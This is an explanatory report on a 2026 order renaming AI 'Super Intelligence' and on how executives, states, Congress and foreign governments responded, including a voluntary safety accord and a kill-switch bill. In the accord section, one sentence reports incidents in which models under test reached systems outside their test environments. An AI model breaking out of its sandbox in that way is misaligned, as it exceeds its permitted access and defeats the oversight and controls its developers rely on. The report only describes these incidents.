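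## Which name did technology companies use?

Technology executives took up "Super Intelligence" much faster than newsrooms, but most used it selectively. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk were saying "SI" at the White House more than a week before Trump's "enemy" post. Later in October, executives at Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft were still saying "AI" to investors.

### The lunch on September 29

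Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson invited industry leaders to lunch in the East Room on the day Trump signed the naming order. That morning, *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) listed 31 people who had accepted, including 19 guests from business and ten administration officials. Among the business guests were the chief executives of Nvidia, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Palantir. Nobody from Apple was on the list. OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, because chief executive Sam Altman was at the company's annual conference in San Francisco.

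Jeff Bezos was on the guest list but probably didn't attend. InternetUA's *Керівники технокомпаній підтримали пропозицію Трампа називати ШІ «суперінтелектом»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge, lists him as a participant. Pearl (2026), in *A Guide to Which AI CEOs Now Say 'Super Intelligence'*, says he did not attend. Pearl checked the executives one by one, whereas The Verge may have relied on the guest list.

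Six of the guests signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names them as Huang, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Musk, who signed for his AI company xAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was on the guest list but did not sign.

The accord asks companies that build frontier models to set up four layers of control. First, a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It should look especially at risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and make sure its models don't break into other people's systems. An internal team should then check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive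 everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

The clause about break-ins was included because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. But the accord recommended little that was new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices.

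Nothing in the accord is enforceable. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution". Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, told reporters it was only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will eventually turn the measures into law.

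The accord uses Trump's name for the technology, including in its title. According to Pearl, Trump later presented the signatures as an agreement to use that name. That overstates what the signatories agreed to, because the accord's four layers concern audits and controls, not vocabulary. An executive could sign to support outside auditing and still say "AI". At OpenAI, Brockman signed, and a week later Altman was posting about "AI" on X.

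### When Trump signed the order

News reports leave some doubt about whether Trump signed the naming order at the lunch. Lawler wrote that Trump made the declaration "flanked by the most powerful figures in tech", which suggests a signing ceremony with the executives present. Basu wrote that the order came "hours later", but meant hours after the America.gov website launched that morning.

Trump signed the order after the lunch. Stanciuc (2026), in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*, reported that Trump told journalists after the lunch that he would sign an order "later that day". Compton also wrote that the order followed the summit. The White House posted the text at 5:17 p.m. Washington time and said in a fact sheet four minutes later that Trump had signed it that day. The executives had therefore signed an accord on "Super Intelligence" before any federal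 agency was ordered to use the term.

### Before the "enemy" post

Huang was the most eager early adopter of the new name. He used it repeatedly in a panel discussion at the White House, and when he once said "AI", he corrected himself and said "I am going to get good at this", according to Lawler. Musk also corrected himself to "SI". Some other executives who appeared with Trump that day kept saying "AI".

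On October 4, Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of his rocket company, SpaceXSI. This was a bigger step than Huang's comments in a panel discussion, because a company's name stays on its contracts and products. Musk announced the change four days before Trump's "enemy" post, so the post can't have been the reason.

Bezos probably gave his Fox News interview before the post too, since Stanciuc was quoting it the next morning. He runs an AI company, Project Prometheus, but no longer runs Amazon, so his praise for "SI" is weak evidence of what Amazon's managers would say.

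Zuckerberg is harder to classify. Meta was already promoting "personal superintelligence" by July 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump's Order* (2026). Tech Brew (2025) reported that Zuckerberg spent most of an earnings call that month on the subject. He was still promoting it in August 2026, when *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* (Mion, 2026) described his plan to make it available to everyone.

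Zuckerberg and Trump also mean different things by the phrase. Zuckerberg has used "superintelligence" for something Meta hopes to build, while under the government's definition Meta had already been delivering Super Intelligence to the public for years. The similar wording is mostly a coincidence, although a convenient one for Meta, so it is weak evidence that Zuckerberg adopted Trump's term.

Representatives of other companies would not discuss the name with Lawler on the record. Privately, some said their companies generally supported the change and planned to say "SI" when they met the president or worked with the federal government. Others didn't expect it to catch on outside those settings. One compared it to "Gulf of America", which many oil executives adopted in external and internal communications.

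Lawler published these comments on October 1, a week before the post, so at least some companies had already decided to choose their words according to the audience.

### After the post

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, moved fastest, though he had not been at the lunch. Within hours of the post, according to InternetUA, he announced that the company's product AIforce would become SIforce. "The era of Super Intelligence is here," he wrote on X. Intentionally or not, the new name was close to that of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump had announced four days earlier.

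Siegler ranked Benioff first among the executives signaling loyalty, but noted that strange branding is normal at Salesforce. The change also took little effort, since it replaced one letter. Even so, the timing makes this the clearest case of a company changing its language in response to the post.

Nadella's blog post followed on October 10. He used the new name throughout, called for an "emergency brake" on the technology, and argued that the companies that build frontier models should not be the only ones guarding against those models. Siegler noted that Microsoft would be glad to sell that protection. Nadella's argument could matter to federal policy, so it made sense for him to use the administration's vocabulary.

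Huang carried on as before. Nvidia announced that it would put $1 billion into science, including research on "super intelligence".

According to Pearl, Altman had not used the term in public by October 12. Pearl's most recent example of him writing "AI" dates from October 6. Pearl also pointed out that Altman would have to rename OpenAI to embrace the new name fully. The company also has reason for caution because it has published plans for governing "superintelligence" in the older sense since 2023, and those plans would be confusing if the same word also covered its current chatbot.

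Amodei had signed the accord and had reportedly dined alone with Trump shortly before the lunch. But Pearl found that he had been quiet in public since then, and marked his position with a question mark. A few weeks of silence from one executive is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought about the name.

Apple doesn't appear to have taken a public position, although Tim Cook's earlier trouble with Trump is Siegler's main example of what an executive has to fear. Apple had less to change than most companies because it named the AI features it introduced in 2024 "Apple Intelligence", which leaves out "artificial", the word Trump dislikes.

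### What they told investors

Large companies hold a conference call with investors every quarter to discuss their results. Executives read a prepared statement and then answer questions from financial analysts. The calls are a useful test of whether companies use the new name because the main audience is shareholders and executives have to improvise some answers.

According to the CNBC analysis that MIT Technology Review cited, only Zuckerberg and Musk used the new name consistently on the third-quarter 2026 calls, while executives at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, said "AI".

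Musk does not seem to have used "SI" consistently. On Tesla's call of October 21, he said the company's humanoid robots were not yet using any kind of advanced "AI or SI", according to the South Korean reporter 문 (2026), in *AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*. The government treats the two terms as names for the same thing. Musk may have been covering both names, or he may think of SI as something more advanced. SpaceX was more thorough, using "SI" in place of "AI" in its quarterly reports from the third quarter on.

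Zuckerberg told investors the same day that Meta's goal was to bring everyone a personal SI. This wording comes from a Korean translation, so he may have said "superintelligence", the word he had used for more than a year.

The table compares what each company told investors with what its leaders or founder said or did elsewhere.

| Company | Elsewhere | To investors, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
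| Meta | Zuckerberg promoted "personal superintelligence" from 2025 | Zuckerberg used the new name |
| SpaceX and Tesla | Musk corrected "AI" to "SI" and promised SpaceXSI | "SI" in SpaceX's report; "AI or SI" on Tesla's call |
| Microsoft | Nadella's blog post used only the new name | "SI" eight times in the shareholder letter; "AI" on the call |
| Alphabet | Pichai signed the accord | "AI" |
| Amazon | Bezos, its founder, praised "SI" | "AI" |

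Microsoft is the most revealing case because it used both names with the same audience in the same month. The shareholder letter, which Nadella signed, describes Microsoft as entering the era of SI and discusses how it can deliver the practical results that countries and companies want. Such letters go through many drafts, and journalists and officials read them as well as shareholders. On the call, Microsoft's executives said "AI" as they discussed revenue and answered questions.

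24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) gives a conflicting account. It relays a Yahoo Finance claim, posted on October 22, that all three companies had "ditched AI for SI" in their earnings releases. This could be true of Microsoft even though its executives said "AI" aloud, because an earnings release is written. But 문's report that Microsoft kept "AI" when it announced its results and used "SI" in the letter is more specific than the three-sentence social media post. That post is the only source for the claim about IBM.

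The October comparison does not include Nvidia and Salesforce, the two most enthusiastic adopters, because their financial quarters end in late October and they report later than the others. It also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private that month and held no public earnings calls.

### Agreement or fear

Some executives may simply like the name. Huang and Musk adopted it before Trump had threatened or insulted anyone over it, and Bezos gave a reason unrelated to the president. Huang also shares Trump's view that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, according to InternetUA, so a cheerful name fits what he already believed. It suits his business too, because Nvidia sells the chips that fill data centers, and local opposition to data centers threatens its sales.

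But agreement doesn't explain very well why companies used different names with different audiences. Musk came closest to using the new name with everyone, because he put it in a company report. Microsoft's executives dropped it on their earnings call, and the anonymous representatives who talked to Lawler described a plan to use it mainly where the government would hear it.

Siegler reads the post as a loyalty test because he thinks these executives were afraid of losing Trump's favor. Benioff's timing supports this reading, and so does how much some of the companies could lose. Nvidia, for example, needs federal permission to sell its most advanced chips in China, and it would make little sense for Huang to risk that over a choice of words.

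Much of the conduct has a more ordinary explanation that fits neither account exactly. Suppliers often adopt a customer's vocabulary, and the federal government is a very large customer. A sales team that writes "SI" in a presentation for the Department of Energy needn't agree with Trump or fear him. The plan the representatives described to Lawler sounds like this kind of courtesy, and they made it before Trump had given them a reason to be afraid.

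The post itself seems to have changed few minds. Among well-known executives, only Benioff and Nadella clearly adopted the name in the days after it, and Nadella's company, Microsoft, kept saying "AI" to analysts. Fear of Trump also doesn't easily explain which name companies used. Alphabet and Amazon have both had to fight federal antitrust suits, so they have at least as much reason as Microsoft to keep Trump happy, yet their executives said "AI" on public calls. They may have thought the risk was small, or that Trump was unlikely to read the transcripts. Trump's promise in late November that the SEC would make the term "mandatory" gave listed companies a new reason to think about the wording of their filings.

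## How did Congress, the states and other countries respond?

No government, American or foreign, appears to have responded to Trump's "enemy" post. The quickest official response to his earlier naming order came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-10-26 on September 30, the day after Trump signed his order and eight days before the post. Newsom's order keeps the name "artificial intelligence" in the state's agencies.

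### California

Newsom told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" regardless of "any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government", as quoted by Giella. A California agency should therefore write "artificial intelligence" even when it describes a federal program that now uses the term "SI".

The California governor's office treated the order partly as a joke. Its press release, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), has the subheading "Signs executive order declaring the obvious". It gives no reason for keeping the name and instead quotes Newsom's jibe that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House". Newsom was blunter elsewhere, calling the rebrand "bullshit" and warning that it should "scare the hell out of everybody", according to IBTimes UK's *Newsom Fires Back at Trump's AI Rebrand* (2026).

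Newsom could have given a more practical reason. Since January 2025, several of California's legal codes have shared one definition of artificial intelligence. An agency that adopted another name would have had to keep explaining that it meant what state law calls artificial intelligence.

He signed the order alongside a batch of new AI laws. One bars employers from relying only on AI to discipline or fire someone, and another requires them to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff. The laws also bar lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI. If the state had described these rules as covering "Super Intelligence", a manager might have assumed they didn't apply to an ordinary program for scoring employees.

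N-10-26 changed very little legally, because California's agencies could have kept the old name without it. The naming order applies only to the federal executive branch, and the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government can't order state officials to carry out a federal program. The press release describes N-10-26 as "permanently" settling the name, but a later governor can revoke it.

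Newsom's office has so far kept using the old name. On November 19, six weeks after the post, *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) promoted the state's "nation-leading AI framework." Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and Xavier Becerra is expected to succeed him. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported in early December that Newsom was planning another order, which would let agencies start work on new AI safety rules before the legislature had passed them. Newsom's dispute with Trump over who should regulate the technology has much larger consequences than their dispute over its name.

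### Other states

No other state seems to have copied Newsom's order, and none seems to have adopted "Super Intelligence". The lack of adoption is weak evidence that states are resisting the term, because many legislatures don't meet in the autumn. Texas, for example, has a Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The legislature would have to amend the act to change its name, and the next regular session begins in January 2027.

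Republican states have adopted a name change from Trump before. In 2025 Florida replaced "Gulf of Mexico" with "Gulf of America" in its state laws. A state that wanted to please him could likewise replace "artificial intelligence" in its laws in 2027. That would take more work, because companies have to obey state AI laws and would want to know whether the new words changed their duties.

### Why the name in federal law is up to Congress

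Trump can't change a word in a federal statute by himself. Under the Constitution, the House and Senate must pass the same text and present it to the president, whether they are making a new law or amending an old one. Congress once let President Bill Clinton cancel individual spending items after he signed a bill, but the Supreme Court struck that power down in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) because canceling an item amounted to amending the law.

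Wiley Rein points out that the scope of federal law would change only if Congress passed conforming amendments, which make older laws consistent with a new one.

A law giving "artificial intelligence" a second official name could be simple to draft. When Congress renamed food stamps in 2008, it provided that references to the old name in other laws count as references to the new one. A similar clause could add the second name throughout federal law without changing the term's definition.

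Finding the votes for a bill would be harder. The nearest precedent is the Gulf of America Act, which Marjorie Taylor Greene sponsored to make Trump's name for the gulf permanent. The House passed it 211 to 206 in May 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers, but it does not appear to have become law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Greene, who has since left Congress, also opposed Trump's later plan to have the SEC require "Super Intelligence".

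A bill based on Kratsios's proposed definition would face worse odds from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

### Ted Lieu's guarantee

On Tuesday, December 1, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, guaranteed on X that from next year Congress would not use the new name "SI" for artificial intelligence. He made one exception, for a frontier language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence".

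Giella presented this as a prediction that Congress won't comply with Trump's order. "Comply" is misleading, since the order never applied to Congress. Lieu also can't guarantee the result. House Democrats had just chosen him as caucus chair, so he will have some influence over the majority's agenda, but members choose the wording of their own bills, and any Republican can write "SI" in one. He can more safely predict which wording will get through committees that Democrats run.

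Lieu's exception could also cause confusion, because it would keep Trump's abbreviation but use it in roughly the older technical sense, for a few models at most. A law about "SI" would then apply to almost none of the systems that a NASA press release calls "SI", and readers would have to check which branch of government wrote a document to know what the term meant.

Lieu's own bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, singles out the most powerful systems without giving them a new name. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would require the developers of those systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The sponsors chose the title two months before the renaming, so Moran was not defying Trump by putting "AI" in it.

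Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on November 26 that Lieu wants Congress to pass the shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress, when Republicans still control both chambers. If the bill passed under its current title, Trump would have to decide whether to sign a law with "AI" in its name. His agencies could still say "SI" in press releases about the law, because the naming order exempts only the statute's own words.

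### A bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. That same month, Trump gave all AI a name almost the same as "artificial superintelligence." According to a November article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In the first week of December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged Congress to ban superintelligence.

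If a law banning Super Intelligence defined the term, a court would be unlikely to apply the ban to a spam filter, even though the executive branch's use of the term would include one. Judges apply a statute's own definition, and the naming order defines Super Intelligence only for the order's purposes, so NASA's wording in a press release wouldn't change what the law bans.

The risk would be greater if Congress banned "superintelligence" without defining it, because a judge would look for the word's ordinary or technical meaning when the law passed. After several years of official usage, a company accused of breaking the law could produce thousands of federal documents that use nearly the same term for any AI. The company might still lose, but its argument would no longer be absurd.

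The clash is harder to avoid in a campaign speech. An opponent could tell voters that Sanders wants to ban the technology that sorts their mail. Sanders could answer that the matter is urgent because the White House has announced the era of Super Intelligence. Both could exploit the same confusion without misstating the government's official vocabulary.

People would disagree about what the bill covers even without the new name. Reason claimed in a headline that it "would criminalize today's AI", and the dispute over "precursor" traits is about systems' capabilities rather than the name officials use for them.

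Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and described it as a priority for the next Congress. That wording avoids the problem because Trump has not renamed recursive self-improvement.

The Sanders–Casar bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If it became law, the president could give the department an additional name, as he did with the Department of Defense, but could not replace the original.

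### Governments abroad

Trump told the United Nations in September that he hoped the world's documents would switch to his term too. No foreign government seems to have adopted it or formally protested it. Euronews' *'Artificial' is out* (2026), published two days after the speech, summarized the change as an instruction to American diplomats. Foreign ministries could likewise treat it as a decision about how Americans talk.

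The October 8 post gave foreign governments even less to answer, because Trump neither mentioned other countries nor demanded anything of them. Taken literally, the post insulted several allied governments, including Canada's, which appointed a minister of artificial intelligence in 2025. But a foreign leader who complained would have started a quarrel with Trump over a single sentence on social media. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the name.

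Many other governments also have the old name in laws and programs that they would have little reason to change. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act dates from 2024, and the European Parliament and the member governments would have to agree on an amendment to change its wording. India's government started the IndiaAI Mission the same year.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasize crime and national security, but kept "AI" in the name. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was still using the old term on November 30, 2026, when he called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of the technology. His office published the appeal under a title that includes the words "humans must remain in control of AI". His subject was control, and his use of the usual word is not evidence of a deliberate snub.

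### A name that translates badly

In English, a space and capital letters distinguish Trump's term from the older technical term "superintelligence". The two are harder to tell apart in several other languages. Euronews published its story in more than a dozen languages, and some editions translated the new name as the ordinary word for superintelligence.

| Language | Artificial intelligence | Trump's name in Euronews | The older technical term |
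|---|---|---|---|
| German | Künstliche Intelligenz | Superintelligenz | Superintelligenz |
| Spanish | inteligencia artificial | superinteligencia | superinteligencia |
| Polish | sztuczna inteligencja | superinteligencja | superinteligencja |
| French | intelligence artificielle | super intelligence | superintelligence |

The term is most ambiguous in German, which writes it as one word and capitalizes every noun. "Superintelligenz" is also the title of the German edition of Bostrom's book. A German official who reads that Washington is promoting "Superintelligenz" in schools cannot tell from the word alone whether it means chatbots or a machine that outthinks humanity.

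Trump's complaint about "artificial" doesn't apply well in Chinese either. The first half of the Chinese name for AI, *rengong zhineng*, means "man-made" and can describe real things, such as a man-made lake.

### International texts

A government can choose its own words in a speech, but it needs other governments' consent to put them in a joint text. In a small example, American representatives said "SI" at the Security Council meeting on September 23, but the URL of the US mission's page for Kratsios's speech, to which Wiley Rein links, still gives the subject as "artificial intelligence and international security".

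Diplomats also prefer to reuse phrases that countries have already accepted, because a new phrase can reopen an old argument. The United States helped to write the accepted phrases on this subject, leading a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems" that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Delegations that dislike the new name can point to that text.

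The naming order's definition of Super Intelligence has an international origin. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies that includes the United States, agreed on a definition of an AI system, and Congress used nearly the same words in the law that Trump's order cites. American and foreign negotiators can therefore still mean much the same technology when they use different names for it. They would lose that advantage if Congress narrowed the definition.

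No text that the United States has negotiated with other countries since September appears to use "Super Intelligence" as the agreed name. The White House used it in its October 4 statement about an international science agreement, but that statement shows only how one side describes the deal. The State Department's page on Pax Silica also gives only the U.S. description. U.S. partners began joining that initiative in December 2025, nine months before the renaming, so they can't have been endorsing the new name.

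It is too early to conclude that other countries have refused the new name. International texts often take months to draft, and negotiators may have settled the wording of some before Trump's speech. Such texts could also print both names, as UN documents do for the "Falkland Islands (Malvinas)", over which Britain and Argentina disagree.

Trump has a better opportunity at the Group of 20 (G20), a forum of major economies. The United States holds its presidency in 2026, and in 2025 Trump announced that the leaders would meet at his Doral golf resort near Miami on December 14 and 15, 2026. The host's officials usually prepare the first draft of the leaders' declaration, so his could put "Super Intelligence" in it. But the G20 works by consensus, so any other member could object.

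Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and Burnham plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI. So British officials, who still use the term "artificial intelligence", will probably draft the next major G20 text on the subject.
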